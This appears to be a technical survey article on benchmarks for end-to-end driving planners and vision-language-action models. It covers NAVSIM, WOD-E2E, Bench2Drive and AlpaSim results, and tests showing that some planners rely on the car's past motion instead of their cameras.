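NAVSIM needs the positions of all nearby objects, but some, such as a flock of birds, have no clear outline. Its rules also don't suit every emergency, because leaving the road may be the safest way to avoid a crash. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses human judgement instead. Its Waymo dataset has 4,021 recordings, each 20 seconds long, of situations that make up less than 0.03% of driving. Models plan 5 seconds ahead.

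For each rated scene, the raters and software worked in four steps:

1. A rater found the earliest moment at which the problem was visible and the car had begun to respond.
2. A prediction model generated up to 64 possible trajectories from that moment. Software then picked a varied set, usually fewer than 12.
3. A rater chose three of these, including at least one good one.
4. Each trajectory started with 10 points. It lost 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. Raters could deduct more for several faults at once.

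A program then compares the model's plan with the three rated trajectories at 3 seconds and at 5 seconds. The plan gets a trajectory's full rating at each of these times if it is within a rectangle around that trajectory's position. If the rated trajectory starts at 11 metres per second or more, the plan may be up to 1 metre to either side and 4 metres ahead or behind at 3 seconds. At 5 seconds, the limits are 1.8 and 7.2 metres. At lower starting speeds, the limits shrink to as little as half these values.

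Outside the rectangle, the score falls quickly:

score = s × 0.1^(r − 1)

Here s is the rating, and r is the plan's error divided by the limit, in whichever direction gives the larger value. The program takes the best match among the three trajectories at each time, averages the two results, and raises any average below 4 to 4.

Suppose a plan stays 1.2 metres to the side of a trajectory rated 10. At 3 seconds, r is 1.2 and the score is 6.3. At 5 seconds, the plan is within the limit and scores 10. The final result, called the Rater Feedback Score, is 8.2.

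This allows for several good trajectories, but it doesn't fully solve the problem of direction. If the best trajectory stops just before a pedestrian, a plan that ends 7 metres further on can still be inside the rectangle at 5 seconds. Because the minimum score is 4, a plan to drive into a wall can also score the same as a sensible plan that resembles none of the three trajectories.

The ratings add information that distance lacks. Across 19 entries, Xu and colleagues found that a lower average distance from the recorded path was only mildly associated with a higher rater score. WayNet had one of the lowest distances but a much lower rater score than most entries. HMVLM, a VLM, had a larger distance than many entries but one of the highest rater scores.

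Among the 2025 results that Xu and colleagues describe, a VLM called Poutine scored highest, at 7.986. UniPlan, the best planner without a language model, scored 7.779. In 2026, versions of DriveMA scored just over 8, though perhaps on different scenes. The raters' top choices mostly scored close to 10, so these models still fall short of them in unusual situations.

### The leading results of 2026

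On navtest, the best VLAs that output a single trajectory score about 91.3, which is 3.5 points below the human drivers. In November 2026, Fu and colleagues reported 91.27 for their model, DriveBase+, and listed a published score of 91.3 for LaST-VLA. Drawing a different random sample from the same model can change its score by more than the difference between these two models' scores.

Some higher scores come from choosing among several plans. Using the correct answers to pick the best of six raises the score by 0.90 to 1.34 points for most of the planners that Fu and colleagues tested, but a car on the road doesn't have those answers. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) lists ReflectDrive at 94.7 with this kind of help and 91.1 without it.

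A learned scorer is a fair alternative because it doesn't need the correct answers. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models What to See and Where to Look* (2026) used DrivoR's scorer to choose among 12 plans from a VLA and reached 92.7. *FPD-Drive* (2026) lists another VLA, ChainFlow-VLA, at 94.8, level with the human drivers. That score may also come from choosing among candidates, so it may not be comparable with the single-trajectory results.

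Planners without a language model have exceeded the human score. *DriveZero* (2026) reports 95.3 for its largest version, and *TerraTransfer++* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 95.5.

| Planner | Date | Language model | navtest | navhard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | – | – | 94.8 | – |
| DriveBase+ | November 2026 | Yes | 91.3 | – |
| VLA with DrivoR's scorer | July 2026 | Yes | 92.7 | – |
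| ChainFlow-VLA | May 2026 | Yes | 94.8 | – |
| DriveZero-Scale | September 2026 | No | 95.3 | 57.1 |
| TerraTransfer++ | October 2026 | No | 95.5 | 59.4 |

The two planners with the highest scores on a test made from recordings of human driving did not learn by copying human trajectories. For TerraTransfer++, Xiong and colleagues first trained a driving program in a simple simulator, where copies of it controlled all the moving vehicles and covered more than 2.4 billion kilometres. They then trained a camera-based planner to reproduce the program's plans.

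The comparison shows that a planner can do well on this test without a language model. Because the training methods also differ, we can't conclude that language models make planning worse.

A model can also score above the human drivers overall while scoring below them on safety. DriveZero-Scale scores 92.5 for progress, 5 points more than the humans, which adds about 2 points to its overall score. But it scores 99.2 for avoiding collisions, 99.4 for staying on the drivable area and 97.3 for time to collision, while the humans score 100 on all three. Its collision score means that it caused a collision in roughly 100 or more of the 12,146 scenes. Some of these collisions might not happen on the road, where other drivers would react.

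The VLAs fall behind human drivers mainly on safety. ReCogDrive's 8-billion-parameter version, which scores 90.9 overall, makes almost as much progress as the human drivers (86.1 compared with 87.5). But it scores 98.1 for avoiding collisions, and it leaves the drivable area in about 230 scenes.

On navhard, even the best planners score far below the maximum of 100. In March 2026, PDM-Closed led Cao and colleagues' table with 56.6, even though it received the exact positions of other road users and a detailed map. Camera-based planners have since scored higher, but navhard's two-stage score still leaves much more room for improvement than navtest does.

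### What these scores leave out

A model's original NAVSIM score can rise while something that score doesn't measure gets worse. Fu and colleagues scored four models before and after reinforcement learning. In three of them, the original score rose while the version 2 score on the same scenes fell by 3.8 to 6.1 points, mainly because successive plans agreed much less often. In the ReCogDrive models, the score for this agreement fell from above 85 to below 28. A car that follows such plans may keep switching from one planned speed or path to another.

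Some models also score much lower when the camera images are less clear. Fu and colleagues added artificial fog and snow to the navtest images. AutoVLA's score fell from 89.5 to 59.2 in fog and 56.9 in snow, while DriveBase+'s fell from 91.3 to 89.3 in fog and 86.0 in snow. In 17 of 55 pairs of models, the model that scored higher on clear images scored lower in snow. Only the images were changed, so the test doesn't account for slippery roads or how people drive in bad weather.

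NAVSIM scores also depend little on traffic behind the car, because the benchmark doesn't penalize the planner when another vehicle hits the car from the rear. A plan that brakes sharply for no reason may lose points for comfort and progress, but not for the crash it could cause. Measuring that risk requires simulated traffic that responds realistically and a car that keeps replanning as the situation changes.

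## Does the model use what it sees or extend its past motion?

Because a car that is moving steadily usually keeps doing so, a planner can often match its recorded path without seeing the road. Most driving VLMs receive the car's speed and recent path as text, so they could score well by extending that motion and making little use of the images. Researchers have tested for this by removing inputs, replacing them with false ones and placing obstacles in the car's path.

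### A planner without cameras

*Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) describes a planner that uses no cameras, lidar or map. Its input is 21 numbers: the car's last four positions and headings, its velocity and acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. Judging by the sizes of its three layers, it has about 283,000 parameters. This table shows its nuScenes results as the researchers added inputs. The last row shows VAD, the best camera-based planner in their comparison.

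| Input | Average L2 error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Past path | 0.97 m | 0.49% |
| And acceleration | 0.49 m | 0.30% |
| And velocity | 0.35 m | 0.23% |
| And command | 0.29 m | 0.19% |
| VAD, with cameras | 0.37 m | 0.14% |

The full version was closer to the human path than VAD was. It had more collisions, but the difference was two or three of the 4,819 test samples.

Two of these inputs contain information that a car driving itself would not have. The command depended on where the recorded car went over the next 3 seconds, a practice Zhai and colleagues describe as common. The past path came from a human driver. If that driver had already begun to brake for a pedestrian, the model could continue braking without detecting the pedestrian.

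In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) therefore left the past path out of their small network's inputs. The network still had an average error of 0.35 metres and a collision rate of 0.37%. VAD, scored with the same software, had 0.37 metres and 0.33%.

In the same study, when VAD received blank images, its object detection failed completely, but its average planning error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. When it received normal images but half the car's actual speed, the error rose to 3.19 metres.

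### Why steady driving hides the problem

Li, Yu and colleagues classed 73.9% of nuScenes as straight driving. In such scenes, the car's current speed and direction predict its next 3 seconds of motion well. If the driver unexpectedly starts braking at 2 metres per second squared one second into the plan, the car will be 4 metres short of the extrapolated position at 3 seconds, an error that could be fatal. But if this happens in one plan out of twenty, it adds only 0.2 metres to the average error at 3 seconds.

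Averages can also hide the benefit of perception. When Li, Yu and colleagues trained a simple camera-based planner to recognise the map as well, its collision rate fell from 2.25% to 0.78% in turns but rose from 0.40% to 0.91% on straight roads. The overall rate got worse because turns made up only about 13% of the test scenes. The usual nuScenes measures also don't count how often a planner crosses the edge of the road. The planner without cameras did so in 2.93% of cases, compared with 2.47% for VAD.

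The same weakness can appear in training, because a network learns whatever reduces its error most easily. *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), from KE:SAI, a group that publishes open driving models, describes the resulting "copycat problem", in which the planner learns to keep its current speed and brakes too late when the car ahead slows down. On the road, the past motion comes from the planner's own driving, so it no longer contains a human driver's reactions.

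Zhai and colleagues called their network an impractical toy and expected planners with perception to be much safer. Their result shows that a good nuScenes score is no evidence of perception, though a particular camera-based planner may still use it.

### The DriveMind experiments

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, tested VLMs that write out their reasoning before they plan, whereas the planners in those earlier tests had no language model. They built a dataset called DriveMind from about 50,000 moments in nuPlan, covering 61 types of situation. Each example combines images taken by eight cameras at a single moment with three text inputs, which they call priors: the car's velocity, its states over the last 3 seconds and a point on the route ahead.

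GPT-4.1 wrote the reasoning for the training examples, using nuPlan's labels for objects, lanes and traffic lights. Its input also included the path the driver went on to take, along with instructions to word the decision as a prediction. People checked about 5,000 examples and found two that needed rewriting.

The researchers then trained versions of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL on different combinations of these inputs. They tested each version on 200 scenes from each of 14 types. The errors are the average distances between the planned position and the driver's position at the end of a 3-second plan.

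| Images | Written reasoning | Priors | Open-loop score | Final error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | All | 92.56 | 1.02 m | 2.15% |
| Yes | No | All | 92.58 | 1.02 m | 2.55% |
| No | No | All | 92.92 | 0.98 m | 2.45% |
| Yes | Yes | Velocity and route | 82.82 | 2.08 m | 5.09% |
| Yes | Yes | Route only | 57.70 | 4.05 m | 5.27% |
| Yes | Yes | None | 54.56 | 4.60 m | 6.58% |

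The model with neither images nor reasoning planned as well as the complete one. The open-loop score is lenient, since a scene's average final error can reach 8 metres before the score drops, but the two models' errors in metres were also similar. The complete model had slightly fewer collisions, but this may be chance, because with another VLM, LLaVA-1.6, the complete version had more collisions than the blind one (3.05% versus 2.09%).

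The result held in harder scenes such as turns, lane changes and heavy traffic, where the complete model scored 91.31 and the blind model scored 91.53.

After training, Song and colleagues also changed the complete model's inputs. Replacing the images with a contradictory scene lowered its score only from 92.56 to 92.36. When they replaced the decision at the end of its reasoning with an incompatible one from a different scene, the score was 92.39. They conclude that the model plans from the priors and that its reasoning is a by-product.

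### Attention, false velocities and a reversed past

Attention weights in a language model determine how much each earlier token contributes when the model computes the next one. Song and colleagues measured these weights in a version also trained with reinforcement learning. While the model generated its reasoning, the share of attention on image tokens rose from 2.9% in the early layers to 11.5% in the last. While it generated the trajectory, the final layer gave 1.8% of its attention to image tokens, 27.0% to the priors and 19.4% to the reasoning.

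These figures fit the researchers' explanation but are weak evidence for it. Attention to a token doesn't show how much that token changes the answer. Information from the images could also reach the trajectory through the reasoning, which received almost a fifth of the attention. The tests with replaced images and decisions provide more direct evidence.

Another test added a false sideways velocity to the text and left the images unchanged. The researchers divided the resulting shift in the plan's endpoint by the shift that plain extrapolation would cause:

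ratio = |p − p̃| / (δ · v · T)

Here p and p̃ are the endpoints before and after the change, v is the car's speed, δ is the false sideways velocity as a fraction of v, and T is the 3-second horizon.

| False sideways velocity, as a share of speed | Average shift of the endpoint | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.55 m | 1.00 |
| 6% | 2.17 m | 1.47 |
| 10% | 5.89 m | 2.17 |
| 30% | 15.46 m | 2.04 |

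At 2%, the plan moved exactly as far as extrapolation would move it. At 10%, it moved 5.89 metres, which is more than twice as far as extrapolation would move it and wider than a traffic lane. The model probably planned a turn, because sideways velocity in the recordings often marks the start of one. GPT-4o, which had no special driving training, also followed the false velocity, and its plan shifted by 2.55 metres at 10%.

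The researchers then mirrored the sideways part of the car's past path and kept its current state, so a car that had been drifting left appeared to have been drifting right. The model's plan also changed direction. In every sample they inspected, the written reasoning still correctly supported the original manoeuvre, while the trajectory went the other way. OmniDrive, a driving model whose training includes reasoning about alternative actions, also reversed its plans.

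### What reinforcement learning changed

Song and colleagues next tried reinforcement learning on 1,000 further examples. They rewarded the model for positions and speeds close to the driver's, and for putting its reasoning and answer in the right format. This did not help the complete model, whose score fell from 92.56 to 92.25. A model trained only on these rewards, without imitation, scored 77.84 with the priors and 27.84 when they were removed.

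The researchers also tried rewarding the models for mentioning the traffic lights, signs and road users that mattered in the scene. The models learned to mention more than 70% of them on average, but a 10% false sideways velocity still shifted the endpoint by 5.77 metres in one version and 4.42 metres in another.

The rewards make this result less surprising. A model can earn nearly the full reward for position and speed in ordinary scenes by extending its past motion, and it can earn the reward for naming a red light without stopping at it. The experiment shows that these rewards don't link what the model sees to how it plans. It did not test rewards for agreement between the model's words and its path, such as DriveMA's.

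### How much follows from these tests?

The large drop without priors is weaker evidence than it looks, because any planner would need to know the car's speed, even one that understood the scene perfectly. The images all come from a single moment, so they don't show how fast the car is going. A speed guess that is wrong by 1.5 metres per second puts the car 4.5 metres out after 3 seconds, close to the 4.60 metres that the researchers measured. The comparison also lacks a version with neither images nor priors, which would show how much the images contributed once the priors were gone.

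For the same reason, part of the response to a false velocity is reasonable, since the plan should change when the speedometer reading changes. But the images show where the lane goes, and a driver drifting sideways would steer back into it within 3 seconds. The model kept drifting or turned further. The mirrored past is stronger evidence that the model extends its past motion, because the unchanged images showed the bend in the road.

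The 3-second horizon also favours extrapolation. At 1 second the complete model scored 98.91 and the blind one 98.95, so images could hardly improve the result. In a closed-loop test, the blind model scored 92.54 and the complete one 92.38. But the other road users repeated their recorded movements, and the scores are for 1, 2 and 3 seconds, which suggests that each simulated drive was too short for small errors to build up, as they would if a blind model had to follow a winding road for a minute.

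A VLM that learns by imitation from ordinary driving, and is given the car's motion and route as text, can learn to plan almost entirely from that text. Its written reasoning can also be correct but have no visible effect on the plan. Short tests on ordinary driving won't reveal either problem.

The experiments don't show that every driving VLM has these faults. In Counterfactual VLA, for example, supplying the correct meta-actions made the trajectories much more accurate, so the trajectories did depend on the words.

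### Models whose plans do depend on the images

Later tests have found effects of very different sizes. In *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?*, He, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested the 3-billion-parameter Impromptu VLA on nuScenes recordings and in NeuroNCAP, a simulator that puts the car on a collision course with another vehicle. They gave the model one front image and 3 seconds of past motion as text. *VITAL* (2026) describes a planner that represents motion with tokens tied to visual changes.

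| Model | Measure | Correct images | Images removed or mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveMind's complete model | nuPlan open-loop score | 92.56 | 92.36, mismatched |
| Impromptu VLA | nuScenes L2 error | 0.311 m | 0.333 m, removed |
| Impromptu VLA | NeuroNCAP safety score | 1.555 | 1.328, removed |
| VITAL | NAVSIM score | 79.4 | 52.3, mismatched |

For Impromptu VLA, removing the images increased the nuScenes error by 7.1% and lowered the safety score by 14.6%. In one rare scenario, with a stationary car ahead, the model braked when it had the images and drove on when it didn't.

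However, the images reduced collisions only slightly, from 79.3% of runs to 76.6%. Reducing the images to a tenth of their resolution lowered the safety score to 1.066, below the score with no images, while shuffling large blocks of the image raised it to 1.680. The model evidently responds to its images, but they don't reliably make it safer.

VITAL lost a third of its score when given mismatched images, so it was clearly using its image input. The drop may overstate how much the correct images add, because a wrong image can do more harm than a missing one. AutoVLA's large drop in artificial fog is similar evidence that a VLA's plan can depend heavily on its images.

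The contrast with DriveMind may be partly due to NAVSIM, which excludes most scenes where extrapolation works. When Fu and colleagues retrained a VLA without the ego status, its NAVSIM score fell by only 0.63 points, from 86.83. This shows that a good NAVSIM score doesn't require the ego status itself, although the model could have worked out the speed from the car's past positions if it still received them.

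When used as driving controllers without further training, some general VLMs barely respond to images. In the simulations in *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision–Language Control* (2026), several models gave almost the same command whatever the image showed. The images contained enough information to measure the gap to the car in front, since a simple program did so to within 9 centimetres on average. A controller that always chose "slow" outperformed one that used the geometry of the scene, which is another reason not to judge perception from a driving score.

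### When the model detects an obstacle but brakes too late

A model can fail to brake because it hasn't detected an obstacle, or because the detection has too little influence on the plan. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026) separated these causes in Alpamayo 1.5 using pairs of simulated scenes that were identical except for a stationary obstacle in the car's lane, 8 to 30 metres ahead.

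In the scenes with an obstacle, 58.1% of the planned trajectories ran into it. Yet a simple classifier using the model's internal image features detected almost perfectly whether an obstacle was present. Most plans braked when the obstacle was 8 metres away, some almost to a stop, but too late to avoid it.

The researchers removed one input at a time from 120 recorded clips. Removing the car's past motion changed the planned distance along the road roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras did. The result was similar in 120 clips of roadworks, crowds and unusual vehicle behaviour, so unusual scenes alone didn't make the model rely on its cameras for speed. The two effects were much closer in size for steering, which suggests that the model uses its cameras much more for steering than for speed.

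In 273 recorded scenes, the planned distance had a correlation of 0.65 with the car's speed and 0.01 with the distance to a stationary object. This is weak evidence about how the model responds to hazards, because most of the objects were cars parked at the kerb, which a good driver would also have passed without braking.

The most convincing test let the model replan repeatedly in simulations built from real recordings. The researchers made the vehicle ahead stop and selected the 24 scenes in which the car had to brake to avoid it. The images did change the model's plan, since it drove about 2 metres per second slower than in runs where that vehicle kept going, but it didn't slow enough to avoid a collision in 13 of the 24 scenes.

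All the hazards were simulated, and Alpamayo 1.5 may respond differently to real ones. This is hard to check with recorded driving, because human drivers rarely approach a stopped obstacle in their lane at speed. Cercola and colleagues found only a handful of such moments in nuScenes. A planner could fail in all of them with almost no effect on its average score.

### Adding speed and route points late in training

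One remedy is to withhold the easy inputs until the network has learned to use its cameras. KE:SAI trains a camera-based planner with 68 million parameters in three stages:

1. The network learns to recognise road users and the layout of the road from images. It receives neither speed nor route points.
2. It learns to plan, now with the car's speed but still without the route.
3. It receives points 40, 60 and 80 metres ahead on the route. Training leaves out each point 91% of the time and no longer changes the part of the network that processes images.

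All three route points are missing in about 75% of the examples in the last stage (0.91³), so in those the planner has to rely on the images and the speed. The route points are still useful at a fork.

The network also receives an image from one second earlier, so it can estimate motion from the cameras, which DriveMind's models could not do.

With the same amount of computing, adding the route points last worked better than supplying them from the start, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of withholding speed. KE:SAI's planner also has no language model. A VLM developer could likewise leave the speed and route out of the prompt at first, but a model that already handles text well might still come to depend on them once they are added.

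### Directing the model to the relevant parts of the image

*Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models What to See and Where to Look*, from July 2026, describes a way to train a VLA to focus on vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights. A detector draws boxes around these objects in the image. One copy of the image encoder receives the marked image, another receives the plain one, and training makes their outputs similar. This teaches the second copy to emphasise the objects without the boxes.

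The method also projects the human driver's path onto the camera image. One VLM learns to predict the path in image coordinates, and another receives those coordinates as text and plans the trajectory in metres.

A version trained on ordinary driving questions and written reasoning scored 86.4 on NAVSIM. Training with the boxes raised the score to 87.1, and adding the image path raised it to 88.2. The improved planner also gave more attention to the marked objects while writing waypoints. The tests didn't include blank or mismatched images, so they don't show how much more the plan depended on those objects. Running both models took 3.03 seconds on a data-centre graphics card. A car moving at 15 metres per second travels about 45 metres in that time.

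### Better reasons, or a direct link to braking?

Alpamayo keeps hindsight out of its reasoning labels more strictly than DriveMind does. This should make the reasoning a better guide to planning, but only if the reasoning affects the trajectory.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested this in Alpamayo-R1, Alpamayo 1.5, AutoVLA and ORION. They replaced each model's reasoning with an edited version and measured how far the trajectory moved. For example, they changed "nudge left" for a truck on the right into "nudge right" for a truck on the left. Even a harmless change of wording can move a trajectory, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase:

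effect of meaning = shift after the edit − shift after a paraphrase

In all four models, changing the meaning moved the trajectory much less than blanking the cameras did. The DriveMind result was different because the images hardly mattered there either.

Manalu and colleagues criticise the DriveMind study for comparing separately trained models, because such a comparison can't show whether one model's plan depends on its own reasoning. This criticism doesn't apply to the test by Song and colleagues, who replaced the decision in a trained model. But they reported only average scores, which can stay the same even when individual paths change. Measuring how far each path moves can reveal those changes.

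Cercola and colleagues saw the same weak link between explanations and planned motion when they turned a stopped vehicle sideways 8 metres ahead of the car. The share of Alpamayo 1.5's explanations that called for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the planned distance changed by only 0.41 metres. So far, causally structured labels have not been enough to make the reasoning control the car's speed.

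*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, 2026) found no correlation across models between correctly answering questions about causes and planning accurate trajectories. When a prompt described a change to the scene, the models' paths either changed too much or stayed close to the original.

A more direct remedy changes how the action head produces the trajectory. Alpamayo 1.5 uses flow matching, and Cercola and colleagues added a correction to each step, without retraining the model:

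X(τ + δ) = X(τ) + δ · v − η∇E

As before, X is the unfinished trajectory, v is the direction given by the network, and δ is the step size. E grows when the plan goes beyond a safe stopping point, ∇E is the direction in which E grows fastest, and η sets the strength of the correction.

When the researchers supplied the obstacle's exact position, the share of trajectories that hit it fell from 58.1% to 14.5%. All the remaining collisions were at 8 metres, where there was too little room to stop. In the 24 scenes with a stopping vehicle, collisions fell from 13 to none. The action head could therefore already produce the necessary braking.

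A car on the road doesn't have the obstacle's exact position, so a small network was also trained to estimate the obstacle's distance from Alpamayo's own image features. At simulated sites not used in its training, using these estimates reduced the share of trajectories that hit the obstacle from 65.0% to 11.7%. This automatic version failed in a different simulator. Retraining helped it find vehicles there, but it still had trouble telling a stopped vehicle from one driving ahead.

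## How do these models drive when their own errors build up?

NVIDIA's *AlpaSim E2E Closed Loop Challenge* (2026) points out that a small planning error can change what the car observes later and how much risk it faces. Only closed-loop tests show this effect.

### How a small error grows

Suppose a car is a distance e to one side of where a good driver would be. Each new plan removes part of this offset and adds a small error of its own:

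e′ = ge + b

Here g is the share of the old offset that remains, and b is the new error. The table shows the offset for a planner that makes five plans a second and adds 2 centimetres of error each time.

| Share of the old offset that remains (g) | Offset after 5 s | Offset after 10 s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.19 m | 0.20 m |
| 1 | 0.50 m | 1.00 m |
| 1.05 | 0.95 m | 4.19 m |

If g is below 1, the offset settles at b / (1 − g), here a harmless 20 centimetres. If g is above 1, each plan adds more to the offset than the last one did.

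Because of covariate shift, the same planner may correct small offsets near the middle of the lane, where training recordings contain many views, but make things worse when the car is half over the kerb and pointing off the road. Short tests can miss this, because after 5 seconds even the worst planner in the table is off by less than a metre.

Speed errors can also sustain themselves. In one *Alpamayo-R1* example, the model reasons that it should stop at a stop sign and then drive on, but its trajectory stops halfway and never resumes. If a car followed that plan, its recent path would soon show no movement, and a model that tends to extend past motion would plan to remain stopped. Reinforcement learning corrected the error in this example.

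### Traffic that replays and traffic that reacts

The simulated car's own errors build up in every closed-loop test, but simulators differ in how they move other road users. The simpler method, log replay, moves them as they moved in the recording. Suppose the recorded car drove at 10 metres per second, with another car following 8 metres behind at the same speed. If the planner drives at 9 metres per second, the replayed car hits the planner's car after 8 seconds, although a real driver would have slowed down. In NVIDIA's example, the simulated car changes lanes, and a replayed vehicle in the next lane may continue on its recorded course.

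Reactive traffic avoids these false collisions by controlling the other vehicles with a rule or a learned model. But if the simulated drivers always brake in time, a planner that forces its way into small gaps will score well. Results therefore depend on how realistic the other drivers are, which is hard to check in the dangerous situations that matter.

### Bench2Drive

Bench2Drive runs in CARLA, a simulator with computer-generated towns. It has 220 short routes covering 44 types of situation, such as a pedestrian crossing as the car turns. The success rate is the share of routes that the car completes properly within the time limit. The driving score starts as the percentage of the route completed and falls with each traffic infraction. For example, if hitting a vehicle multiplies the score by 0.6, a car that finishes its route after one such collision scores 60.

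In late 2026, Zhang and colleagues listed published results for about two dozen planners. This is a selection, with the average L2 error on recorded CARLA driving in the last column:

| Planner | Language model | Driving score | Success rate | L2 error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | 1 billion parameters | 85.07 | 67.27% | – |
| UniDrive-WM | 7 billion | 79.22 | 56.36% | 0.64 m |
| AutoVLA | 3 billion | 78.84 | 57.73% | – |
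| PGS | None | 78.08 | 48.64% | 0.77 m |
| ORION | 7 billion | 77.74 | 54.62% | 0.68 m |
| DriveMoE | 3 billion | 74.22 | 48.64% | 0.38 m |
| DiffAD | None | 67.92 | 38.64% | 1.55 m |
| UniAD | None | 45.81 | 16.36% | 0.73 m |

Even SimLingo, which trained on a larger dataset of its own, fails about 72 of the 220 routes. The path error in the last column is a poor predictor of the results in the other columns. DiffAD's error is twice UniAD's, but its driving score is 22 points higher. DriveMoE stays much closer to the recorded path than ORION but drives slightly worse.

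The list leaves out *LEAD* (2025), earlier work by KE:SAI's researchers. *LEAD* reports state-of-the-art closed-loop driving in CARLA from imitation learning, so SimLingo's first place in the table does not prove that the best CARLA planner needs a language model.

Small differences in this table mean little. When Zhang and colleagues ran ORION's published model themselves, its driving score was 75.40 instead of 77.74, and it completed about 11 fewer routes. That drop is larger than the gap between ORION and UniDrive-WM. Both models are also much better at emergency braking than at merging. ORION scores 78% on braking and 25% on merging, and UniDrive-WM scores 80% and 30%.

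CARLA differs from real roads in that its images are computer graphics and its dangerous events follow scripts. It can also stop its clock while a model computes, in which case the test doesn't count the delay. Zhang and colleagues timed three VLAs at about 250 milliseconds per step, during which a car at 15 metres per second would travel almost 4 metres. Training in CARLA seems to help with real images, since *LEAD* reports gains on NAVSIM and Waymo data, but those tests use recordings.

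### AlpaSim

AlpaSim, NVIDIA's open-source simulator, starts from recordings of real roads, and NVIDIA offers more than 900 reconstructed scenes. Each simulated drive repeats the same cycle:

1. The simulator renders camera images from the car's current position. It uses a 3D reconstruction of the recorded scene, made of many small, soft-edged blobs of colour (a method called Gaussian splatting).
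2. The planner receives the images and returns a trajectory.
3. A controller follows the start of the trajectory, using a version of the bicycle model for the car's motion.
4. The car ends up in a slightly different place, and the cycle starts again.

In the *Alpamayo-R1* tests, the AlpaSim score is the average distance between failures:

score = kilometres driven / (off-road events + close encounters)

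A drive ends at its first failure. A second version of the score leaves out close encounters that weren't the car's fault, such as when another vehicle hits it from behind.

These images look more like real camera images than CARLA's do, but they get worse as the car moves away from the recorded path. NVIDIA's researchers therefore ignored any failure that happened more than 4 metres from that path. This leaves some of the largest errors out of the score, such as when a car takes a wrong turning and crashes there. The other road users in these tests repeated their recorded movements. Many of the scenes come from drives in which nothing went wrong, so they may contain few of the hazards that cause real crashes.

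### What reasoning added to Alpamayo-R1

NVIDIA's researchers compared *Alpamayo-R1* with a version they trained on the same driving examples but without the written reasoning. This tests the effect of reasoning better than comparing models from different laboratories, because the data and basic design stay the same.

The widely quoted 12% improvement in planning accuracy comes from recordings of difficult situations. Each model produced six trajectories, and the researchers measured the average error of the best one over 6 seconds. Reasoning reduced this error from 0.994 metres to 0.868. Writing only a meta-action before the trajectory reduced it to 0.928 metres, about half as large an improvement. In more ordinary scenes, reasoning reduced the error by 4.8% when the models were given the route and by 1.6% when they weren't. These figures are for the smallest, 0.5-billion-parameter version.

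The closed-loop test used 75 demanding AlpaSim scenes of 20 seconds each, or 25 minutes of driving at most:

| Measure | Trajectory only | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes in which the car left the road | 17% ± 3 | 11% ± 2 |
| Scenes with a close encounter | 4% ± 3 | 3% ± 2 |
| Distance between failures | 0.38 km ± 0.04 | 0.50 km ± 0.08 |
| The same, counting only at-fault encounters | 0.86 km ± 0.11 | 0.87 km ± 0.18 |

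The 35% reduction in off-road events means that the car left the road in about 8 scenes instead of 13. This is reasonable evidence of an improvement, although the test is small. The 25% reduction in close encounters is a drop from 3 scenes to about 2, far less than the margins of error, and the at-fault score hardly changed. The results suggest that reasoning helped the car stay on the road, but they don't show that it helped the car avoid other road users.

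Two other changes had larger effects. Flow matching reduced the error on recordings by only 5% compared with the six compressed tokens, but it raised the at-fault score from 0.59 to 1.27 kilometres. An open-loop test alone would have understated this improvement. In a separate reinforcement learning experiment, rewards for good and consistent reasoning reduced close encounters from 6.9% to 6.2%, and adding a safety reward reduced them to 3.7%.

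NVIDIA also drove a test car with *Alpamayo-R1* in city traffic. The car handled complex situations without human intervention, and in the published example it waits at a red light and then turns. NVIDIA's account gives no distance, hours or number of drives, so the test shows that the system works in a car but doesn't measure how safe it is.

### The later Alpamayo models

NVIDIA has since published AlpaSim results for four models on much larger sets of scenes. The figure for Alpamayo 1 is from NVIDIA's model card, *Alpamayo R1 10B*, and the figure for Alpamayo 2 Edge is from a report by the Chinese technology outlet 雷峰网, *英伟达博客发声*.

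| Model | Parameters | Scenes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1 | 10 billion | 910 | 0.73 ± 0.01 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 (March 2026) | 10 billion | 913 | 1.37 ± 0.10 |
| Alpamayo 2 Super (August 2026) | 34 billion | 913 | 1.50 ± 0.13 |
| Alpamayo 2 Edge (November 2026) | 2 billion | 875, three drives each | 15.15 km per at-fault or off-road event |

The score almost doubled from Alpamayo 1 to 1.5. It is unclear whether Alpamayo 2 Super improved on 1.5, because the margins of error overlap, even though it has more than three times as many parameters. The two models' errors on difficult recordings were also nearly the same, at 0.916 and 0.911 metres. NVIDIA has not repeated the comparison with a trajectory-only version for these models. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1.5*, the model card for Alpamayo 1.5, still lists the 12%, 35% and 25% figures, with a note that they had yet to be updated for the larger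 model.

The results for Alpamayo 2 Edge and Alpamayo 2 Super aren't directly comparable, because the Edge result counts only at-fault and off-road events and uses a different set of scenes. Edge's tenfold better result therefore doesn't show that the smaller model drives ten times as far between failures.

Alpamayo 2 Edge was also trained for this kind of test, using reinforcement learning in AlpaGym, which runs a model through repeated cycles of planning and observing in AlpaSim. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* argues that these cycles expose the compounding errors that recordings miss. It also introduces a learned traffic model, so other vehicles in AlpaGym can react to the car. NVIDIA credits this training with the 48.9% improvement in closed-loop driving. If that figure refers to the distance in the table, the model previously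 drove about 10 kilometres between events.

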